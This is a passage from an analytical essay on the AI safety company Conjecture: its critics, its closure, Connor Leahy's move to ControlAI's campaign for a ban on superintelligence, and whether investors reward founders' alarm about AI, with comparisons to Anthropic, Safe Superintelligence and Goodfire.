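Public evidence since then suggests that Leahy's alarm did not shut him out of policy discussions. According to Wikipedia, he took part in the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and has testified before Canada's House of Commons. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the campaign he later joined, links to a December 2025 Guardian article about scores of British parliamentarians who had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Campaigns advertise their successes, though, and some officials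 may have stopped listening without saying so. AI also became far more capable over those years, which probably made all warnings about it more believable. Still, the broad loss of credibility that the critics feared does not seem to have happened in Britain.

### The argument over fairness

Conjecture said the critics had focused on Leahy's faults, mentioned nothing good about him, and treated mistakes he had admitted as signs of dishonesty. It accused them of using confidential discussions with the Future Fund and its regrantors, which they denied. It asked them to rewrite the text as a series of questions, offered to debate anyone in public, and proposed that every AI organisation answer a questionnaire about its safety plans. The critics said they did not have time for a debate, and regretted that Conjecture did not engage much further.

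They made some changes before publishing and more over the next few days:

- They softened the tone, especially about Leahy, and acknowledged more clearly that he had corrected an early mistake.
- They replaced their advice against working at Conjecture with a general preference for most other safety organisations, and described the kind of person whom the company might suit.
- They urged readers to ask people they trusted before accepting the allegations of misrepresentation.
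- They added the specific example of springing governance, and a section on the leaders' limited record in research.

The critics withdrew none of their main criticisms. Shah persuaded Marius that advice against working somewhere should not need stronger evidence than advice in favour. An organisation has every reason to recommend itself and to correct its critics' mistakes, whereas few people gain anything by warning others away. Marius still thought the critics should have expressed themselves less confidently.

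One response, *against anonymous hit pieces*, demanded that the critics disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. It was also posted anonymously, and a reader remarked that this rather supported the critics' fear of retaliation. The response suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations could check the critics' details and keep their names private. Such a panel could have told readers whether a critic worked for a competitor, but to assess the allegation about two pitches it would also have had to speak to the confidential sources.

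The critics also pointed out that Conjecture's position might discourage criticism. It was hosting MATS and ARENA, the training programmes that Open Philanthropy paid for, and people who wanted a place on them might hesitate to offend the host. The critics recommended a more neutral arrangement. The London branch of MATS had its own company by the end of that year, though nobody seems to have said whether the criticism was a factor.

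### Which predictions came true

The critics were better at predicting Conjecture's commercial difficulties than at predicting how it would respond to them.

| What the critics expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| The company would need a route to profit | It looked for enterprise customers and released programming tools |
| Product development might hit a wall | Sales fell well short of costs in 2024 |
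| It would then build larger language models to get better products | It gave no public sign of doing so |
| It would change direction again within a few years | Its work moved to programming tools and then to policy campaigning |
| Its alarm might cost it credibility with politicians | Politicians continued to invite Leahy, and many in Britain supported regulation |

Conjecture moved towards products, as the critics expected it would if investors pressed for profit, but this does not show that any investor did. The founders had planned to sell software from the start, and they needed the money.

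Conjecture also deserves little credit for staying out of the race. By late 2024 its founders could not afford to train even the experimental "empty" model their own research called for, so they could not have competed with OpenAI. If Verbalize had earned $50 million a year, they would have had to choose between improving the product and keeping their promise not to advance AI's capabilities, and nobody knows which they would have chosen.

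Conjecture's reply to the critics was closer to what it later did. It told them that anyone who really wanted to stop the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it.

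## How did the work move to policy campaigning, and why did the company close?

Leahy was already campaigning when Conjecture told its critics to push for a ban. He had signed a public call for a pause in March 2023, and for the next three years he ran the company while asking governments to stop the largest AI developers. Conjecture changed its product in 2025, apparently because it was short of money, and Leahy announced in March 2026 that it was closing. He then became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit he had worked with since 2023.

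The founders' beliefs about timing made politics attractive. If alignment needs 30 more years of research at the current pace and AGI is five years away, either researchers have to work six times as fast or somebody has to delay AGI by 25 years. Conjecture started with the first approach, but by 2023 it had narrowed its research to one agenda. A delay would help every research group, including those with better ideas than Conjecture's.

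Leahy also expected AI's capabilities to jump suddenly, as he told the less pessimistic Rohin Shah in December 2022. If AI improves gradually, governments can tighten the rules after each system causes some minor harm, but after a sudden jump the first clear warning may come from a system that nobody can switch off. The rules therefore have to be in place before the jump.

### The first demands

The pause letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Conjecture was not about to train such a system, so the pause would have affected it little. In May 2023 Leahy also signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI,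 Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. The statement did not call for a pause, so they could sign it without changing their plans.

Leahy made more specific proposals at the House of Lords that year. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a web page that collects his views from essays and interviews, he asked for legal liability for developers, a cap on the computing power used to train a model, and a tested ability to halt powerful systems already in use.

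Liability would make developers as well as users pay for damage. Leahy's example was voice cloning, which lets a fraudster imitate somebody's relative on the phone. If a cloning tool earns its developer £200,000 a year and fraudsters use it to steal £1 million, a developer who has to repay the victims will restrict or withdraw it. However, liability does little to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay compensation.

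The cap was meant to deal with that. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each fragment of text, so GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI trained on about 400 billion fragments, needed about 1.4 × 10^22 calculations. A cap of, say, 10^24 would allow training runs 70 times as large. GPT-4 probably needed about 20 times that cap. Leahy defended a limit on computing power because developers cannot predict which abilities a larger model will have. They can predict fairly well how much better it will be at guessing the next word, but they cannot tell from that when it will learn to write a computer virus.

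A fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves each year, then after three years a cap of 10^24 allows what would once have taken 8 × 10^24. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would restrict more companies that it had not affected before.

In the summer of 2023, Conjecture's staff also published recommendations for the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, had to sell his shares in Conjecture when he took the job. That November, the government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited Leahy to speak. By then Leahy was one of the best-known people in Britain calling for a pause, so he may have been invited without Hogarth's help.

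Leahy doubted beforehand that the summit would achieve much. He worried that it would not deal with systems more capable than humans at business, politics and science, and he accused the big AI companies of trying to avoid government oversight. He was admitted to the summit, which the anonymous critics of June 2023 might not have expected, because they considered his outreach alarmist. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm, but they did not agree to the pause he wanted.

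### ControlAI and the case for saying it openly

Andrea Miotti, who had led policy work at Conjecture, started ControlAI in the autumn of 2023. In the weeks before the summit, Leahy campaigned with ControlAI for a halt to AGI development while still Conjecture's chief executive. Accounts differ on whether he co-founded ControlAI or only advised it until he became its US director in 2026.

That autumn, founders Leahy and Alfour explained why they wanted to ask openly for a halt. They wrote that they had discussed pauses with AI safety researchers, investors, business peers and politicians. They complained that too many of these people wanted AGI development to stop but thought this was impossible, and so publicly asked for something milder. Leahy and Alfour considered this dishonest and thought it made a halt less likely.

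Their second point holds under some conditions. If 100 politicians all privately want a ban, but each will say so only after 20 others have, nobody speaks and each concludes that a ban has no support. If a campaign persuades 20 of them to go first, the other 80 follow. But if only 30 of the 100 privately want a ban, the campaign will stall at 30 even if it persuades the first 20. Meanwhile, someone who asks for a milder rule may get it.

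ControlAI's next campaign, in the winter of 2023, was against deepfakes, which are faked pictures, recordings and videos of real people. Leahy argued publicly in January 2024 that regulating them was a first step towards stopping AI from killing everyone. Politicians already understood deepfakes, and a law that held developers responsible for them would establish that developers can be responsible for what other people do with their models. The campaign was closer to the gradual approach than the founders' essay might suggest.

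### *A Narrow Path* and *The Compendium*

In October 2024 the campaigners published two long documents. Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan for governments. It has three phases:

- In the first, countries pass laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.
- In the second, they set up international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo those laws.
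- In the third, researchers work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

ControlAI defines superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A regulator cannot use this definition as a test, because by the time a system meets it, the regulator may be unable to act. In their plan, Miotti and his co-authors therefore proposed banning things that would come earlier, such as AI that improves other AI faster than people can follow, and AI that can break out of the computers it is supposed to run on. They also wanted developers to show in advance what a system would be able to do.

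The last requirement resembles Conjecture's research. The founders had designed Cognitive Emulation so that developers would know a system's limits before releasing it. If a government adopted the requirement, a company that could show those limits would be allowed to sell its systems while its larger rivals waited. Conjecture never showed that it could meet the requirement, but an investor who believed in Cognitive Emulation had a commercial reason to like the policy.

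A 20-year ban is difficult because it has to hold everywhere. If ten countries could each build superintelligence and each has a 2% chance per year of breaking the agreement, the chance that all ten keep it for 20 years is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If each country's yearly chance is 0.1%, it is 82%. The ban's success therefore depends mostly on the second phase, which has to make violations rare or catch them early enough to stop them. Leahy has argued that this is feasible because advanced AI needs large data centres, which are hard to hide, and chips that only a few companies can make. Better training methods would weaken this argument for the same reason they weaken a cap.

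*The Compendium* argued to general readers that AI on its current path leads to extinction. Five people who had worked at Conjecture wrote it: Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Adam Shimi (who had run the company's Refine programme) and Chris Scammell (who had been its chief operating officer). They blamed the race to AGI on five groups: people who hope AGI will bring utopia if they build it first, large technology companies that want power, believers in technological progress at any speed, people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor, and opportunists who follow the money.

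The last group would include many venture capitalists. Two months later, Leahy and Alfour published their roadmap and sought money for Conjecture's research. They may have seen no contradiction, since they thought investors could fund safe AI as well as dangerous AI. But a potential investor who looked them up would have found both documents.

### Canada

In 2025, while still running Conjecture, Leahy testified to the Canadian House of Commons committee on privacy and ethics. He urged governments to prevent superintelligence, first at home and then through international agreement, and to regulate related technologies that have both ordinary and dangerous uses.

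None of the companies closest to superintelligence is Canadian, so Canada would give up little by passing a ban, though the ban alone would not prevent much. It would mainly help by making an international agreement easier. A government that has already passed a ban can credibly ask others to do the same, and it would not need new legislation before joining a treaty.

The demands had changed a good deal in three years:

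| When | What Leahy or ControlAI asked for |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 2023, House of Lords | Developer liability, a cap on computing power, and a tested ability to halt systems |
| Autumn 2023 | A halt to AGI development |
| Winter 2023–24 | Laws against deepfakes that also bind developers |
| October 2024 | No superintelligence for 20 years |
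| 2025, Canada | National and international prevention of superintelligence |
| 2026 | An international ban with monitoring |

### Why Conjecture closed

Conjecture took about half of its four years to settle on a product. In February 2024, Leahy wrote in Conjecture's *2 Years* that the first ideas for Cognitive Emulation came after "many months of dead ends", and that the plan became clearer in early 2023 but the company needed another year to be sure of it.

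The company switched to a different product in 2025. Leahy described the change in a March 2026 retrospective on his personal site, where he also announced the closure. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* draws on the retrospective and treats the switch as an example of how a shortage of money and commercial competition can redirect a safety research agenda. That is the compiler's interpretation, and Leahy may have given one cause more weight than the other.

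The accounts support the part about money. Conjecture had £2.86 million left at the end of 2024, and it had to last almost 15 months. That allowed about £190,000 a month, less than half the rate at which the company's cash had been falling. So unless investors or customers provided more money, Conjecture must have made deep cuts in 2025. A company with 21 employees and a slow research programme would find it hard to carry on as before after such cuts.

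Competition probably hurt Conjecture. Its last known products, Tactics and the language CTAC, were tools for building programs out of calls to language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and many start-ups released tools for the same programmers, and most of these companies had far more money to spend on them.

Ordinary language models also became more reliable, which weakened much of the sales argument for Cognitive Emulation, though not the safety argument. Leahy had told customers in 2024 that a Cognitive Emulation system would carry out a list of tasks in order every time, while a model like GPT-4 might not. But increasing a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Many customers would be satisfied with that, even though they still couldn't see how the model reached its answers.

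In the retrospective, Leahy also explained why he had turned to politics. He argued that technology had developed faster than the institutions meant to govern it, and that better technology would not be enough without those institutions. He rejected the idea that the outcome is inevitable and said he still wanted technology to serve a good future for people. He thought Conjecture had benefited from being in London, away from the enthusiasm for faster AI in San Francisco.

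Lack of money probably ended the company, and Leahy's view of politics likely determined what he did next. The dates don't fit well with the idea that he closed it because he had come to think research was pointless. He had been asking governments to halt AGI since 2023, but he kept the company going for more than two years after that, through a new roadmap and a new product. If he had simply preferred politics, he could have left much earlier.

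The investors probably lost most of their money. When a solvent British company closes, it pays its creditors first and then divides what is left among its shareholders in the order set by its articles. Conjecture's investors had apparently converted about £21 million into shares in 2024. Even if the company had stopped that December and returned all its cash to them, they would have got back about 14p in the pound, and it kept spending for more than a year after that. Selling its software could have increased the amount, but the investors had no claim on Leahy's later work or on the reputation and contacts he took to ControlAI.

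### What ControlAI does now

ControlAI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI worldwide. It warns that such AI could arrive before 2030 and that nobody knows how to contain or control it. Since November 2024 its staff have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, as well as the British prime minister's office. ControlAI also helps people write to their representatives, and says thousands of these messages won it some of its support in Britain.

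More than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones support the campaign. The British supporters come from both traditional governing parties and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the MPs Anneliese Dodds and John Whittingdale. The two houses at Westminster have roughly 1,450 members, so the British supporters make up at most about 9% of them. That is a lot for a campaign that began its briefings in late 2024, but far from enough to pass a law.

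It is also unclear how many of these lawmakers want a ban. In December 2025 the Guardian reported a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems, which is a weaker demand. Some of the endorsements ControlAI displays are similarly cautious. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, writes that "Control must come first", and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, asks for an international agreement that covers the risks. Both statements are compatible with a ban, but also with letting companies build superintelligence once they can show that it is safe. Politicians who agree that the danger is serious may disagree about which of these policies a government should choose.

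In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the first bill in Congress that would ban the development of superintelligence. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, since it takes only one willing member in each house, but the campaign's central demand is now in a bill that other members can support or oppose. The United States matters more here than Britain or Canada because most leading AI developers are American, which may be why Leahy went to work on the US campaign.

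ControlAI also briefs journalists and online creators and helps them make material about superintelligence. The coverage it displays includes an April 2026 Washington Post report on influencers who warn about AI. Using creators follows from the founders' 2023 argument that politicians are more likely to speak up if they know that voters have heard of the danger, and especially if they know that other politicians know this too.

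When Conjecture introduced itself in 2022, it listed seven investors. ControlAI lists lawmakers who support it, which shows who agrees with it but not who funds it. As a non-profit, it cannot offer a share of future profits, so its donors must want the campaign to succeed for its own sake or have some other interest in its policy. This makes a donation to ControlAI much easier to interpret than an investment in Conjecture, which may have been made for the product plan.

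### Did investors pay for the campaign?

Investors paid for part of the campaigning, whether or not they meant to. Almost all of Conjecture's money came from them, and the company used it to pay Miotti while he worked on policy there and Leahy while he wrote, testified and gave interviews. The company's costs in 2024 were roughly £220,000 per employee. If campaigning by Leahy, Alfour and others took up the equivalent of two full-time jobs that year, it cost about £440,000, or a tenth of the company's probable loss. The real figure could easily be half or twice that. Conjecture published only a balance sheet, which would not show how staff spent their time or whether the company gave ControlAI any money.

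An investor who disliked this could do little beyond complaining or refusing to invest again, because the founders controlled the votes and the board. A refusal would have mattered, because Conjecture needed more money, but outsiders couldn't have told whether she refused for this reason or because the product wasn't selling.

An investor might not have disliked Leahy's campaigning. His interviews made a small company famous, which helps with hiring and finding customers, and a cap on computing power would have restricted OpenAI but not Conjecture. He could therefore have defended much of the campaigning as good for shareholders, though he probably cared much more about preventing catastrophe.

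Moving the campaign into a separate non-profit made it less dependent on investors. ControlAI could ask for a ban without worrying about the effect on the value of anyone's shares, and it could raise money from people who would never have invested in a software company. ControlAI also survived Conjecture's closure. If Miotti's team had stayed inside Conjecture, its budget would have shrunk along with the company's cash.

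The campaign was awkward for several backers because they worked at companies developing the kind of AI it opposed. Karpathy had returned to OpenAI in February 2023, a month before the pause letter, and stayed for a year. In 2024 Gross co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is superintelligence, which ControlAI wants to ban. He and Friedman joined Meta's new superintelligence laboratory in 2025. By then Leahy was asking parliaments to outlaw this kind of work, and his salary had come partly from their investment. Hogarth's position was much closer to Leahy's, but he had sold his shares long before.

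## Do investors reward alarm about AI?

Most of Conjecture's investors probably backed it because its team could train large language models, at a time when few people could and money was plentiful. Little evidence suggests that the founders' pessimism attracted them, though it evidently didn't put them off. But most of them never explained why they invested, and four explanations fit at least some of the evidence.

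An investor might have shared the founders' alarm about AI and wanted somebody to work on the problem. She might have ignored the alarm and backed the team for its skill, or taken it as a sign that AI would soon be very powerful and therefore valuable. Or her stake might have been so small, and the possible gain so large, that the founders' opinions hardly mattered to her. Several of these could be true of the same investor, but each would lead us to expect different behaviour.

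| If investors | We would expect them to | What happened at Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Shared the alarm | Accept lower returns, and keep paying for research when products fail | Hogarth and Bankman-Fried come closest, but apparently nobody rescued the company |
| Bought skill | Approach the team early, and lose interest once many others can do the same work | Friedman suggested a company before there was one, and money ran short by 2025 |
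| Saw a sign of power | Pay most to founders who expect AGI soon and plan to build it | The founders expected AGI soon but promised not to push AI's capabilities forward |
| Risked very little | Make many similar bets and ask for few conditions | The founders kept control and reported few conditions |

### Testing the explanations

Investors who shared the alarm should have cared more about whether the research worked than about whether the software sold. Leahy said that his investors wanted progress more than profit, but the reason he gave for their patience was commercial. He explained in adamShimi's thread that AI was changing so fast that settling on a main product "would not be smart from their point of view".

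Hogarth mentioned both the danger and the sales argument when he explained his investment for Plural, so either may have moved him. Bankman-Fried put far more money into Anthropic. The others have not said that they invested to reduce the risk. When Conjecture ran short of money in 2025, a few million pounds would have kept it going for another year, and several of its backers could easily have afforded that. They may have shared the alarm but concluded that the research wasn't working. Still, if they had thought the work was urgently needed, we would expect them to have provided the money.

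The team's skill explains the beginning of the story better, since Friedman was interested in the team before there was a company to invest in. It also helps explain the end, because by 2025 thousands of engineers could train language models or build software on top of them, and the team's skills were no longer so rare.

However, an investor who wanted only the team's skill would have preferred it to build and sell the best model it could, which Conjecture's founders had ruled out. Investors accepted this, but we don't know whether they would have paid more for a team without such limits.

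The idea that alarm about AI is a sign of its power is somewhat plausible, because Leahy's fear and his commercial confidence both rested on how fast AI was improving. An investor could agree that AI was improving quickly and share his confidence without sharing his fear.

An investor looking for a huge market would care about only one part of a catastrophe estimate, the chance that superintelligence arrives. Suppose two founders both put the chance of catastrophe at 40%. Anna thinks superintelligence is 80% likely to arrive and, if it does, 50% likely to end in disaster. Ben thinks it is 50% likely to arrive and, if it does, 80% likely to end in disaster. They are equally alarmed, but the investor should prefer Anna. If investors think this way, they reward people for expecting powerful AI, and alarm looks profitable only because the two often go together.

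When Conjecture launched, its website described it as an "artificial general intelligence company" dedicated to making AGI safe. A reader asked how other developers could know it wasn't competing with them. Leahy called the wording overzealous and promised to change it, but admitted he knew of no reliable way to prove the company's intentions. The phrase may have appealed to investors for the same reason it worried the reader. Still, investors who wanted a stake in a future AGI had better options in 2022 than a company that had promised not to race for it.

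The small size of the stakes also mattered, mainly because it made the other reasons for investing sufficient. If at least eight backers provided about $25 million, they paid roughly $3 million each on average. For an investor with $10 billion, that is 0.03% of her wealth, equivalent to $30 for someone with $100,000. If she also thinks a company valued at $30 million has a 1% chance of reaching $10 billion, that chance alone is worth $100 million in expectation, before allowing for later share issues. She then has little reason to argue with the founders about extinction. But the same reasoning applies to hundreds of start-ups, so it doesn't explain why she chose this one.

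### How the risk of extinction changes a share and a grant

An investor who cares only about returns may have good reason to ignore p(doom), whatever the founders' estimate is. The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Conjecture or its backers.

Suppose a stake in an AI company will return 3 times the investment if there is no catastrophe, and the rest of the market will return 1.5 times. A catastrophe has probability p and would make every asset worthless, so both expected returns are multiplied by (1 − p). A grantmaker can pay for research that removes 1/100,000 of the risk.

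| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return on the stake | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Expected return on the market | 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Stake divided by market | 2 | 2 |
| Risk that the grant removes | 1 in a million | 8 in a million |

The stake is twice as good as the market whether p is 0.1 or 0.8, so the investor makes the same choice. The grant is worth eight times as much at the higher probability. If catastrophe means the death of all 8.2 billion people now alive, the grant saves 8,200 lives on average at p = 0.1 and 65,600 at p = 0.8. Convincing a grantmaker that the danger is high therefore gives her a reason to pay more, but convincing the investor wouldn't change his decision.

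At p = 0.8 the investor expects to lose money on both investments, so she might still decide not to invest at all and spend the money while she can. If many people thought this way, all companies would find it harder to raise money, whatever their founders believed.

The ratio stays at 2 only if the two returns also arrive at about the same time. Suppose the stake pays out in four years, with a 10% chance of catastrophe before then, and the market investment pays out in 20 years, with an 80% chance. The expected returns are then 2.7 and 0.3, so the stake's is nine times as large. An investor who fears catastrophe in the 2040s therefore has a reason to prefer companies she can sell in the 2030s, which may include a fast-growing AI company. She can even escape the risk altogether by selling to somebody who isn't worried about it.

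Founders' beliefs can also change how much money a company makes. If alarmed founders refuse a third of the profitable work, and the stake's return falls from 3 to 2, the ratio drops to 1.33. If they refuse more than half, the investor does better in the market. Conjecture's founders kept research secret, stayed away from the largest models and spent time campaigning. An investor with no opinion about extinction could reasonably have valued the company lower for this. The founders' alarm might also have raised the return by making them work harder or attracting better staff.

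The grantmaker's side of the example no longer holds if p is high because the problem is close to hopeless. The same money may then remove a much smaller part of the risk. If it removes one part in 800,000 at p = 0.8, it does as much good as removing one part in 100,000 at p = 0.1. If it removes any less, she should prefer to fund work on the problem with the lower p. Leahy expected researchers to run out of time, so a grantmaker who fully believed him might have funded a campaign to gain time instead of the research.

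Finally, financial markets would survive most AI disasters. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack, lawsuits and new regulation could ruin its developer, while most other companies' shares might recover within a month. Investors have good reason to price in that kind of risk, and a founder's warnings might help them do it.

### Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Goodfire

Other companies whose founders worry about AI have raised much more than Conjecture.

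| Company | Money from investors | What it set out to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Roughly $25 million, mostly or entirely by the end of 2023 | Alignment research, without advancing capabilities |
| Goodfire | About $200 million by February 2026 | Understand and edit the inside of AI models |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion by April 2025 | Build superintelligence safely, with no earlier product |
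| Anthropic | $141 billion by October 2026, then $81 billion from its stock market listing | Build the most capable models and make them safe |

The most important comparison is Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). This is far below the 70% median among Conjecture's staff but high for someone selling shares. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before listing, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that a catastrophic incident might cause more damage than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover.

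People bought the shares anyway. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million of them at $83 each, the largest listing ever, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion for the whole company. The shares closed 17% higher that day, which made it worth about $1.75 trillion. (Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave the lower figure in the title for the same closing price, probably by counting fewer shares.)

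The listing shows that a stated risk of extinction does not always deter investors. It is much weaker evidence that the risk attracted them, since they were also buying shares in a company with $16.8 billion of revenue in the previous quarter. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and their lawyers usually prefer to mention too many, because investors who were warned find it harder to sue. Anthropic went further than most. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. But many of Anthropic's pages dealt with ordinary problems such as keeping staff.

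In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, thought that Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, Anthropic's executives and bankers did not expect alarm to raise the share price. They had spoken to large investors and had billions of dollars at stake, so their judgement is some evidence of how investors respond to alarm.

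Anthropic's earlier fundraising better supports the idea of shared alarm. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, led its first round of $124 million in 2021. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022, the month Conjecture launched. So wealthy investors who feared AI were willing to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, but they put most of it into a company that meant to build powerful models itself. They may have thought that safety research needs the best models, or that a careful developer should be among the leaders. They may also have expected a better return.

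Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is closer to a pure test of what investors will pay for people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who had backed Conjecture. Within three months they had raised $1 billion with about ten employees and no product. By April 2025 the company was valued at $32 billion. In 2023, Sutskever had co-written an OpenAI announcement warning that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. SSI's founders called making superintelligence safe the most important technical problem of the time, but said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

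The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was one of SSI's first investors. A year earlier, its co-founder Marc Andreessen had published an essay dismissing the idea of AI deciding to kill people. The firm therefore seems to have invested because of Sutskever's record and the chance to own part of a superintelligence, despite the reason Sutskever gave for making it safe. Conjecture's investors could have done the same on a smaller scale.

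Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, does the kind of research that Conjecture gave up. It studies how neural networks work inside and sells what it learns to people who build or use them. Lee Sharkey, who led Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders, later joined the company. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, partly from Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, argues that nobody knows how to fix AI models' failures because nobody understands how they fail. Someone could agree with that without being concerned about human extinction.

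Goodfire raised about eight times as much as Conjecture with a much less frightening message. But it raised the money in a better market, after Anthropic and others had shown that interpretability methods worked on large models, so we can't infer from the gap how much the message mattered. Goodfire's funding does suggest that Conjecture's original research could attract investors, since investors in 2025 were willing to pay for interpretability research when founders presented it as engineering.

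### Do warnings serve the business?

Some critics think AI companies warn of catastrophe because it helps them, most simply as marketing. The State of AI, a small news site, argued that for five years Anthropic could talk about existential risk without giving up much, and that doing so made its products stand out from its rivals'. A customer choosing between two chatbots may trust the company that worries more about the dangers. Conjecture could have gained in the same way, since a company that sells controllable AI benefits if people fear AI that can't be controlled, but it never sold enough to suggest that this worked.

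A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, has made this accusation several times. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had just published an essay about his own fear of the technology.

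Sacks repeated the charge after 30 November 2026, when Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside AI companies. Amodei also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government to be able to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but said they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

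The argument about fixed costs is sound but incomplete. Rules that cost every developer $5 million a year would have nearly doubled Conjecture's loss in 2024, whereas Anthropic took in that much about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly argued in July that certification would require lawyers, security staff and government contacts, which the largest companies already have and start-ups don't.

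Whether this happens depends on whom the rules cover. A law that applied only to developers of the most capable models would have placed no burden on Conjecture. Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". He also thought it too simple to treat all regulation either as capture or as a check on corporate power. VandeHei and Allen raised a different objection to Sacks, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. If so, exempting small models would protect start-ups but leave part of the danger.

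The proposed wait is harder to explain as a fixed cost. It would burden companies that use their best models to build better ones, which Mowshowitz describes as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If a model speeds up research on its successor, the leading company gains most from using it immediately, so a wait would reduce that company's advantage. But a company that is three months ahead may welcome a rule that makes its rivals wait too. The net effect depends on how much the models speed up research, which outsiders can't easily measure.

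Critics have also asked why Anthropic doesn't just slow down. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies in September to slow down without asking for anything in return. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei wanted to set the pace of AI development while he was ahead of his competitors and preparing to take his company public.

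Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently postponed releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company already has a 14-day version of the proposed wait in force. Because these steps involve a sacrifice, they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay is. But 14 days is much shorter than the proposed 60 to 90, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not adopt most of the plan unless the whole industry did.

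Anthropic's seven founders all say they will donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). People who meant to use fear to get rich would be unlikely to promise that. But the founders have not yet donated the shares, and the remaining 20% is worth $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each.

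Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. He is probably right, but that answers only part of the charge. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, quoted Sacks as conceding in March 2026 that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but saying that the effect would be capture "regardless". A sincere warning can still be good for business, and an investor can profit from it without caring whether the founder believes it.

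Alarm may also become less useful to companies as it spreads. Within hours of Amodei's proposals, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on superintelligence and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global agreement to keep humans in control. Leahy's warnings were more distinctive in 2022, but investors can't use warnings to choose between companies when the heads of all the leading ones are warning about their own products.

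### Attention, access and recruits

Besides any effect on funding, Conjecture's alarm about AI brought it publicity. By June 2023 its critics could link to eight interviews that Leahy had given to journalists and about as many podcast episodes. The chief executive of a transcription start-up with 20-odd employees would not normally get that much attention. Journalists want clear and surprising stories, and Leahy offered one because he was building AI while expecting it to kill him.

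The attention then helped Leahy reach politicians, who invited him to speak as a well-known voice for caution. They didn't need to believe that Conjecture would make money and would lose nothing if it failed, so their interest is not evidence of what investors wanted.

The timing helps to distinguish these rewards from financial ones. Most of the attention came in 2023 and later, after the first investors had committed. When Leahy testified to Canadian MPs in 2025, Conjecture was probably cutting its costs. If fame reliably attracted investment, the company should have found it easier to raise money as its chief executive became better known, but he lost the company even though he kept his audience.

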